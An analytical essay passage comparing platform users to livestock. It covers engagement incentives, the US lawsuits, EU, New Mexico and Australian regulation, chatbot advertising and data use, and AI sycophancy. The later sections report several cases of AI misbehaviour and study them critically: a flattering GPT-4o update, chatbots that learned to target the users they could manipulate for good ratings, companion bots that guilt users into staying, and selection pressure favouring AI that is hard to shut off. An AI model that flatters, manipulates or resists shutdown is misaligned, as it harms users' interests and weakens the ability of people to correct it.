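Planning for the long term can lead a company to treat its users better. Pinterest found that saving pictures and exploring a subject in depth were among the best signs that someone would keep coming back, while a lot of shallow browsing was often a misleading sign (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). But a company that plans for the long term need not aim for B. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of addicted viewers, designed mainly to help reduce addiction. The paper adds that platforms could also use it to keep adults coming back "without reaching the threshold of burnout". A company that did this would be gentler than one that drove people away, but it would still be aiming for a point just short of C.

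Some restraint costs a company almost nothing. Meta (2022) noticed that many of Instagram's daily digest notifications were going to very active users, who would have seen the same stories anyway, and saw a chance to send them fewer. The company has less reason to stop notifying someone who is trying to use Instagram less, because without the notifications that person might stay away.

### Would it help if users paid?

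Users who pay a fixed monthly fee become ordinary customers, and the company earns nothing extra when they spend more time on its platform. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a price unrelated to use have no reason to be addictive. But a real subscription company needs renewals, and may treat hours of use as an early sign that someone will renew.

Users are not always better off without the addictive features, because they then have to pay. Ichihashi and Kim find that users sometimes gain more from free, addictive platforms, since a good free alternative forces each platform to offer them more. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how AI services charge, advertising can benefit a broad range of users if it lowers quality only slightly, but if it lowers quality a lot, the people who value quality most can end up worse off.

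Many companies sell subscriptions alongside a free version with adverts, which gives them a reason to make the free version worse. At Pandora, each extra advert per hour raised the share of listeners with a $4.99 monthly subscription by 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so more than two people left for each one who subscribed. Listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond by subscribing, while the younger listeners were more likely to leave.

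Pandora's researchers later found that the company could raise its subscription profits by giving some people more adverts and others fewer, without losing advertising profit overall. This might make listeners worse off on the whole. A platform can profit by showing more adverts to people who are likely to pay to escape them, so offering subscriptions can lead it to treat some of its free users worse.

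## What can users do that farm animals cannot?

When a platform has no profit motive to protect its users, they have to protect themselves or get someone else to do it. They are far better placed to do this than farm animals because they agree to join, nobody owns them, they still have their data after sharing it, and they can leave, complain, sue and vote. Critics argue that several of these advantages are weaker than they look.

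### Consent

Unlike farm animals, users have to agree to the company's terms before opening an account. Critics usually answer that hardly anyone reads those terms. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* by inviting 543 university students to join an invented social network. The terms required members to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98 per cent of the students missed the clause.

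No court would enforce such a clause. People also sign leases and insurance policies they have barely read. Someone who has used Instagram for a month knows fairly well what it is like. An adult who keeps opening it has agreed to the feed in an ordinary sense, even if friends or habit make it hard to stop.

Consent to data use is much weaker, because people can't see what happens to their data. In the best-known case, a personality quiz on Facebook harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles, which the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica then bought, according to *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026). Only a few hundred thousand of those people had taken the quiz, and the rest were friends of someone who had.

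The critics are right about children. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that two American teenagers who sued the platforms say they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other apps at around 9. A three-year-old can't agree to a contract, and the main platforms' own terms set a minimum age of 13.

### What users get and what they keep

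Users can at least give an opinion on whether they get more than they would have had without the platform. That comparison matters more than whether they receive something they value, since a cow also receives hay, shelter and veterinary care.

Users also keep their data, whereas a cow loses her milk. A woman who uploads a photograph still has it, and she loses nothing when the company records how long she looked at someone else's. Critics can answer that copying data may do harm that taking milk cannot, since a company can use the data to work out what frightens someone and sell that information to a political campaign. People may never notice that their profiles have been copied, and the right to deletion under European law can do little about copies that have already been passed on several times.

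The argument about copying also applies only to data. Users cannot get back an hour of attention, and since nearly all of Meta's income comes from advertising, attention is the larger part of what Meta takes from them.

### Ownership and slaughter

A platform sells advertisers access to its users, but it can't sell the users themselves, lock them in or choose their mates, as a dairy farmer can with cows. If a user stops being profitable, the platform will probably send them more notifications, while a farmer sends a cow to slaughter when her milk no longer pays for her keep.

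Varoufakis and others who compare users to serfs would point out that the company controls the account. It can close it without much explanation, and a baker who finds most of her customers through Instagram could lose her living. This power is serious, but it resembles a landlord's power over a tenant more than a farmer's over a cow, because the baker can still open a stall. Most users also spend only a few hours a day on platforms, whereas a cow is livestock all day. This is the largest moral difference, and anyone who uses the comparison to suggest that users suffer as farm animals do is wrong.

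### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Digg's users did both after the 2010 redesign.

Users are least able to leave the platforms their friends use. Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality, and who would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. The users who most dislike a platform's feed may leave early, so the company tests the next version on those who tolerated the last one.

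Complaints alone don't oblige a company to do anything. They are much more effective when the person complaining can also go to court or vote, so the law is the best test of how much power users have.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Platforms have long been hard to sue in the United States because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields them from responsibility for what other people post. If a girl watches hundreds of videos about starving herself, she generally can't hold the platform liable for what is in them.

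Lawyers for a young woman identified in court as KGM, or Kaley, got around this by suing over the platforms' design, focusing on features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Kaley, who was 20 by the summer of 2026, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

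Meta and YouTube defended themselves through a five-week trial. Their lawyers repeatedly objected that the questions were straying from design into content. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube also argued it offers video sharing and streaming and isn't social media.

In March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the verdict, because a substantial factor need not be the only or main cause. The jury also considered only one person's case, so we can't infer from its verdict how platforms affect most teenagers.

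In early June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Neither had yet given its arguments, but they could obviously challenge the distinction between design and content. Infinite scroll would hold nobody's attention if the posts were dull, so the companies can say any harm came from the posts.

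Meta alone takes in $6 million about every 12 minutes. The verdict matters to the company because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and 3,000 awards of that size would total $18 billion. Courts choose a few of these cases to try first so both sides can judge what the rest are worth.

The companies have since avoided most of those trials. In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other three companies had settled with him (Constantin 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). The first school district chosen for trial settled with all four companies. Two more teenagers were due for trial in Los Angeles in October. Meta settled with one a few days beforehand and with the other on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. The trial was then expected to continue against Snap alone.

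In August, Meta also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change how Facebook and Instagram work, in a settlement with 29 states that a federal judge approved after questioning the lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Claims Journal puts the total at up to $18 billion for nearly every state and territory. The deal ended a trial at which Zuckerberg was expected to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A settlement brings money and changes sooner than years of appeals would, but the public hears less of the evidence and no jury decides whether the claims were true.

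The sum is about 24 days of Meta's revenue at its recent rate. Until recently, harm to teenagers who kept scrolling cost the companies about as little as a cow's discomfort costs McInerney's farmer. Damages and settlements now make the companies pay for that harm, but we can't tell whether the amounts are large enough to change the design of the apps, because Meta has not published how much it earns from teenagers through autoplay or infinite scroll.

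### New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury decided a case that the state had brought against Meta. The jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps, and set a penalty of $375 million.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase of the case. In August he ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large, and ordered it to pay a further $567 million towards state programmes, according to *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* (Moon, 2026). He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm they cause children to pollution. The factory comparison is another alternative to the livestock one, and it is useful to a court because judges have long experience of making factories clean up their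 pollution.

ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order would limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month and require Meta to display warnings, restrict its AI chatbots, hide "like" counts and get better at determining users' ages. Ninety hours a month is three hours a day, about as much as the young adults in the Carleton University experiments were spending on all social media, so the limit would affect only heavy users, who could switch to TikTok once they reached it.

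Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, the features at the centre of the Los Angeles case. He reasoned that other companies use them too, so a ban on Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. McInerney's farmer faces the same problem when competing with neighbouring farms. A court hearing a case against one company is badly placed to solve this problem.

The order also applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. Even the age checks are difficult, because a federal children's privacy law prevents the court from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13 for them.

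A separate New Mexico case also covered adults. In September a jury found that Facebook had deceived users about how it protected their data, including in the Cambridge Analytica affair. The jury counted more than 43 million violations of consumer law, affecting the state's entire population of just over two million. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have exceeded $215 billion. In October a judge set it at $25 billion, and Meta plans to appeal that decision too.

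### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to users. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to do so, even if nobody has proved a personal injury.

In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the act. It said that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the fine could reach 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

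The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July. It told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*. In November it turned to how TikTok ranks videos. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*, the feed recommends more videos about sadness or body image to people who watch them, and this can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults.

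These cases go further than the American ones in two ways. The Commission is challenging the features that Biedscheid left alone, and by pursuing Meta and TikTok together it reduces the risk of handicapping one to the other's benefit. But all three findings are preliminary, so the companies can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, and can then challenge that decision in court.

### Australia's minimum age

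Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. In principle, this is a good way to address the product market trap because it would remove whole groups of friends at once.

Three groups have studied Australia's social media ban for under-16s. eSafety, the Australian regulator, surveyed children before and after the law took effect (EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* gives the figures). A team led from the University of Newcastle followed the same adolescents over time (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). Researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities compared teenagers in July 2026 with a group surveyed in February 2024 (Xinhua, *Australian teens report little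 change in social media use after under-16 ban*, 2026).

| Researchers | Surveyed after the ban | Still on the platforms | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 803 children aged 10 to 15 | 81.5% had used one in the past four weeks | Most used them as often as before |
| University of Newcastle | 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 | More than 85% of under-16s | Steady at 12 to 13, slightly down at 14 to 15, up over 16 |
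| James Cook and Deakin | 136 teenagers aged 14 to 15 | 77% had kept or made an account | Similar to the 2024 group |

The law has had some effect. In eSafety's survey, the share of children with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The Newcastle figures may hide a small effect on use, because 14- and 15-year-olds cut back slightly while older teenagers, whom the law doesn't cover, used social media more. But children who wanted to stay on social media mostly could. In the Newcastle study, 15 to 19 per cent reported using a fake account, and 9 to 29 per cent reported using somebody else's. In the smallest study, platforms had asked fewer than half of the teenagers to verify their age.

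eSafety blames the companies for weak age checks, and also found that parents now know less about what their children do online (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026)). All three surveys measured use, so they can't tell us whether the children who did leave are happier. There is reason to worry about them. A girl who obeys the law while four-fifths of her classmates ignore it is in much the same position as a student who quits TikTok alone, and she may be worse off than before. A ban that is poorly enforced could therefore harm the children who comply with it.

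The government has responded by pressing the companies harder. A bill introduced in June would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* that by October the government was planning to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are preparing similar laws, and would benefit from first examining how Australia checks ages.

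### Who makes the rules

People have also passed many laws to protect farm animals. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in too little space. The ban applies wherever the farm is, so Californian farmers don't lose sales to crueller ones elsewhere. In this respect it is better designed than the order against Meta in New Mexico.

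The hens and pigs had no part in the vote, and they cannot go to court when someone breaks the law. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled, by five votes to two, that an elephant named Happy could not use the courts to challenge her confinement in the Bronx Zoo. A group of humans had to bring even that case for her. On McInerney's curve, human opinion sets the legal minimum for animals, whereas adult users can help set their own. Kaley could also tell a jury what had happened to her.

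The difference is smaller for children, the people these new laws mainly protect. A 14-year-old in Melbourne has no vote, and adults decided for her own good that she should not have an Instagram account. Judging by the fake accounts, many children disagreed. Still, they have options that no animal has. Two 15-year-olds challenged the Australian law in the High Court in 2025, and EconoTimes reports that legal challenges to it were due for hearing in November 2026. Today's children will also be able to vote within a few years.

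### Lobbying, delay and adults

Platform companies also help make the rules, and they have far more money than any group of users. Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the American federal government in 2024, less than an hour and a half of its revenue that year. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Company lobbying was probably not the only reason, since civil liberties groups also opposed the bill for fear it would lead to censorship.

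A platform can also put pressure on voters directly. In February 2021, while Australia's parliament was considering a law to make platforms pay for news, Facebook blocked news on its service there for about a week. It restored the news after the government agreed to amend the bill. Farmers have also lobbied hard against animal welfare laws, but no single farm could cut off a country's food.

Courts are slow compared with companies that change their products every few weeks. New Mexico filed its privacy case in 2021 over data that Cambridge Analytica had used around the 2016 election, and got a verdict in 2026. Facebook's lawyers told the jury that the evidence was outdated, which was probably unavoidable after five years. The appeals could delay any payment from Meta by several more years.

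Adults have less protection than children against design that keeps them scrolling. The privacy verdict covered adults, and the Commission's findings mention vulnerable adults, but the Los Angeles cases, the settlement with the states, the New Mexico safeguards and the Australian law all concern young people. Lawmakers have a fair reason for this, since adults, unlike children, can consent. Meta also argues that the First Amendment gives it the right to manage its platforms as it chooses, and judges may take that argument more seriously when the users are adults. An adult outside Europe who wishes he could stop watching videos at midnight therefore has hardly any legal protection. Farm animals have a similar gap in their protection, because the main American animal welfare statute excludes animals raised for food, which are by far the largest group that people keep.

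## Are AI chatbots being run for engagement and data?

The new laws were written mainly for feeds, but more than a billion people a week now use ChatGPT, a chatbot run by the American company OpenAI. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it doesn't need posts from friends or strangers to hold people's attention. The company could still treat users as a platform does if it made its money from their attention and data and trained the chatbot to keep them talking.

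### Who pays

In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). Sixteen months later the company began showing adverts to American adults who used ChatGPT free or paid $8 a month for Go, its cheapest subscription. By October 2026 OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

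Adverts are still a small part of OpenAI's income. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that they brought in revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a shopping peak that may not last. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the company's total annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Adverts therefore make up 4 to 6 per cent of the total, against almost 98 per cent at Meta. Most of OpenAI's other revenue comes from subscriptions, businesses and software developers.

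The adverts earn OpenAI $2 or $3 a year per person, averaged over a billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI therefore gains about as much from persuading one free user to buy Go as from showing adverts to 30 to 50 others, which gives it a good reason to make ChatGPT worth paying for. But Go subscribers see adverts too, so OpenAI sells their attention as well as charging them.

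The balance could change. Advertising income has at least doubled since August. Total revenue did not grow in October or November, and quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below the company's own projections, so it has a reason to sell more adverts.

Competitors have made different choices about adverts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran a Super Bowl commercial against adverts in chatbots. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) reports that Google and Microsoft show them in their AI search and assistant products, while the AI search company Perplexity has stopped showing them.

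### An advert in a conversation

Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes may see an advert for meal kits under the answer. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the meal-kit company first describes the kinds of conversation in which its product would be relevant. The software compares this description with the current chat and, if the user allows personalisation, with information from the rest of their ChatGPT use. It then holds an auction much like the one on Instagram, weighting bids by relevance. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

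OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisers never see the chats and that adverts are not allowed near subjects such as health or politics. Free users can also refuse adverts if they accept fewer messages a day. But OpenAI is adding tools familiar from other advertising platforms. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a tracking pixel, which is code on an advertiser's website that can report purchases, and custom audiences, which let advertisers target chosen groups of customers.

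Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, promised in the company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts would not influence answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Simo had earlier led the launch of adverts in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday.

The promise about time is more believable from a chatbot company than from Instagram, because every answer uses computing power. Suppose one answer in five carries an advert, one advert in 200 gets a click, and a click brings in $3. An extra answer earns 0.3 cents on average. If it costs 0.2 cents to produce, the company makes 0.1 cents when the answer goes to a free user and loses 0.2 cents when it goes to a subscriber who sees no adverts. These numbers are invented, but they show why the incentive to keep users talking differs between free and paying users, and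 would grow if answers became cheaper to produce.

However, the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had set staff a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal without breaking a promise about time spent.

### What happens to the conversations

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose which posts and adverts people see. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees adverts for hiking boots. It says it does not base adverts on conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, but its examples do not include debt or divorce. Users can avoid the chatbot, but Nusca (2025) points out in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that they cannot opt out.

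Facebook's revised privacy policy covers a user's prompts, the chatbot's replies, any feedback the user gives, and what other people tell the chatbot about that user (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). Under a policy announced on 9 June, Meta also uses records from outside businesses, such as purchases, to tailor its chatbot's answers, and it has removed a control that let people disconnect those records from their accounts (eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses*).

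Of the arrangements in this section, Meta's most closely resembles livestock farming. Its chatbot gives the company another way to collect behavioural data, which it makes money from in its social media feeds. People also tell a chatbot things that a "like" would not reveal.

Companies also use conversations to train new models. OpenAI has long trained on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' chats by default. Anthropic began asking its consumers for permission in the autumn of 2025, and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days. Under its 2025 terms, Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, and for up to three years if a human reviewer had read them. Paying for a subscription does not by itself keep a person's conversations out of training. The economists who want data to count as labour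 have a stronger case with chatbots than with Facebook, because a user who corrects a chatbot's mistakes is doing something close to teaching.

Personal agents, which act for people instead of only answering them, need even more access. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. OpenAI's version, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *Fortune* reported in December that it had become available to subscribers paying $20 a month. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) questions whether ordinary people will hand over so much personal data, and notes that another developer's agent deleted a Meta employee's files.

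An agent that books a table reduces the time its user spends looking at a screen, and so the attention a company can sell. But it may let the company sell something more valuable, which is influence over where the user eats. An advertiser on Instagram has to persuade the woman who wants shoes, whereas a shop that could pay for her agent's choice would not. Neither company has announced that it will sell agents' choices, though both have a clear incentive to do so.

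### How approval turns into flattery

A company can also end up with a chatbot that pleases people at their expense without selling any adverts. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot tells users what they want to hear. It can arise from the way companies train their models:

1. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text, and trains it further on examples of good answers.
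2. The model writes several answers to the same question.
3. The company's software scores each answer, adding up separate rewards for qualities such as accuracy, safety and how much users are likely to approve.
4. The software adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely, and repeats this many times.

If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, whether a frank or a flattering answer scores higher overall depends on how much approval counts. Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9.

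| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training favours flattery once approval counts for more than 37.5 per cent of the score. The weights in a feed's ranking model work in a similar way, but a feed only selects from existing posts. Training changes the chatbot itself, so it will also give more flattering answers to the man's next question and to everyone else's.

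OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

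Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day. The *New York Times* later reported that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

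In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong (*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). OpenAI says such data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone set out to make people dependent. As with McInerney's chickens, a series of changes that each looked like an improvement produced a bad result. Unlike most farmers, the company reversed the changes within days, even though its numbers had looked good.

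Users do not always want such a reversal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model that August, so many people missed the old model's warmth that the company brought it back for subscribers and did not retire it until February 2026. Some of these users were presumably attached to the same manner that critics thought was bad for them.

### What flattery does to people

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Companies have since released newer models, so the rate may have changed.

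The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore be training it to make quarrels slightly worse, and the ratings would show only that users were satisfied. The experiments measured people's intentions soon afterwards, not whether any friendship suffered.

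The worst effects may fall on a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. Real users are harder to read than simulated ones, but if a chatbot did learn to target a few of them, a company that tested it on a few hundred typical people would probably miss the manipulation.

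### Companions that don't want you to go

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. The conversation is the product, so the companies behind these apps have more to gain from prolonging it than the makers of general assistants do.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 farewells from users of six popular companion apps. On five of the apps, the chatbot answered 37 per cent of goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret, or writing as if it were physically holding the user back. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this, so such replies are avoidable.

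The researchers then tried these replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones led to up to 14 times more chatting after the goodbye than a neutral reply. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. This is close to the video app in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the extra use is worth nothing to the user. Some replies also made people more inclined to give up the app, so using them might be unprofitable in the long run. It is unclear whether anyone designed the replies, since a chatbot that has learned from romantic fiction or from users' approval could produce them on its own.

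Evidence on whether chatbots make people lonelier is mixed. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the subject of conversation, not how long people chatted, so lonely people may have chatted more. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, though they also socialised less. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

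De Freitas has also found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, he and other colleagues report that talking to a companion app eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Those studies lasted a week at most. No trial has run long enough to rule out the possibility that a companion app could comfort someone every evening but leave them with fewer friends after a year.

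Attachment of this kind is rare among users of general assistants. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of unusual attachment to it, which would be 1.2 million of the 800 million users it had at the time.

### Reasons to think assistants are different

Most people open an assistant to get something done. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that only 1.9 per cent of consumers' messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent games and role play. Far more asked for practical advice, information or help with writing. In an experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT finished in 40 per cent less time and did better work, using a model far weaker than today's. Companies can charge for an assistant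 that saves users time, whereas a feed that saved them time would fail as a business.

Users can also leave a chatbot more easily than they can leave Instagram. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't cut them off from their friends' social lives, so the product market trap is much weaker. Users are tied to a particular chatbot by its memory of past conversations, which a new one lacks at first. An agent connected to someone's email and bank will be harder to replace, and for people who think of the chatbot as a friend, switching may feel like a bereavement.

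Developers also say they have other aims. OpenAI wants people to open ChatGPT when it can help them and leave it alone otherwise, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency and care. Critics can now hold OpenAI to that description, and no platform has published an equally detailed account of what its feed should do for people.

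These statements describe intentions, and OpenAI has not always kept to them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update. Altman called advertising a last resort, but less than two years later OpenAI had an advertising business with a hundred thousand advertisers. Such promises are most useful where outsiders can check them.

### Evidence that could decide it

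Outsiders can check OpenAI's promise that advertising doesn't shape answers without the company's help. Free users may turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages, so researchers could open several hundred free accounts, switch adverts off in a random half, and put the same questions to all of them. If the accounts with adverts got longer answers, more invitations to continue or more praise for advertisers' products, advertising would be shaping the answers. Comparing free accounts with expensive ones would be less informative, since those may use a different model.

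De Freitas's study of farewells would also be cheap to repeat every year, on general assistants and agents as well as companions. Researchers could test agents by setting up identical purchases and checking whether the agent picks the best offer or one from a business that pays the agent's maker.

The effect on users is harder to measure from outside, but a company could give a random group a franker chatbot for a year, then ask people how their lives were going and whether they were glad of the time they had spent with it. If the franker version left people better off but brought them back less often, and the company released it anyway, that would be strong evidence that it puts users before engagement. OpenAI came close to this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but the flattery had already become a public embarrassment, so we don't know what it would have done if nobody had noticed.

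## Would more capable AI keep people for what they produce?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering chatbot because people ran the company and decided what the software should do. Some researchers expect this kind of control to weaken. They treat today's platforms as a precursor, a mild early form of what more capable AI would do to people. Put together from several of their writings, the argument goes like this:

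1. Platforms already optimise for something they get from people, and not for people's good.
2. Competition rewards companies for doing this.
3. More capable AI will pursue such outputs harder and will depend less on people.
4. People's wellbeing will therefore count only while it serves the output.

If this is right, people also risk substitution, in which someone finds a cheaper source of the same output and no longer has a reason to keep them.

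### Who chose the goal

The first step is largely true of feeds, which still rank content mainly by engagement. But people chose that goal. Facebook's staff set the weights for likes and comments, and could have set them differently.

The platform case is therefore evidence about organisations. A company that can measure clicks every minute but can hardly measure wellbeing tends to pursue clicks, and its software may increase them in ways nobody planned. The case only illustrates what an AI system with goals of its own might do, because ranking models did not choose engagement as their goal. It also includes no example of a platform that stopped needing its users.

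The measured harm to adults' mood is small too, so we can't infer from platforms alone that a stronger optimiser would do great damage. McInerney's curve falls more and more steeply, which gives some reason to worry, but it is a concept and not a measurement.

### Does competition reward it?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes competition between platforms as a kind of natural selection. Selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some spread faster than others. Feeds meet all three because companies try different designs, keep and refine those that hold attention, and drop the rest. The result is "survival of the most addictive", in which platforms that refuse to use addictive designs lose influence or are outcompeted altogether by those that do.

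Hendrycks and colleagues name no platform that refused to offer addictive content and failed for that reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the safer claim that healthy competition has not prevented such content from spreading. Competition could fail to stop addictive content without rewarding it, and the evidence on whether it does reward it is mixed. Google gained by halving its mobile search adverts, and in Ichihashi and Kim's model a rival makes platforms more addictive only when users have little spare attention. Laws can also change which design succeeds, if they apply equally to rivals.

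Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same selection among AI systems, because developers build on their own most successful models and copy those of their rivals. This would favour models that work on their own, replace labour or are hard to switch off. The researchers call such traits selfish because they expand AI's influence at people's expense, even if the system intends no harm. One of their examples is a charming AI that people grow attached to and refuse to give up. Something like this happened two years later, when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for about six months because users protested.

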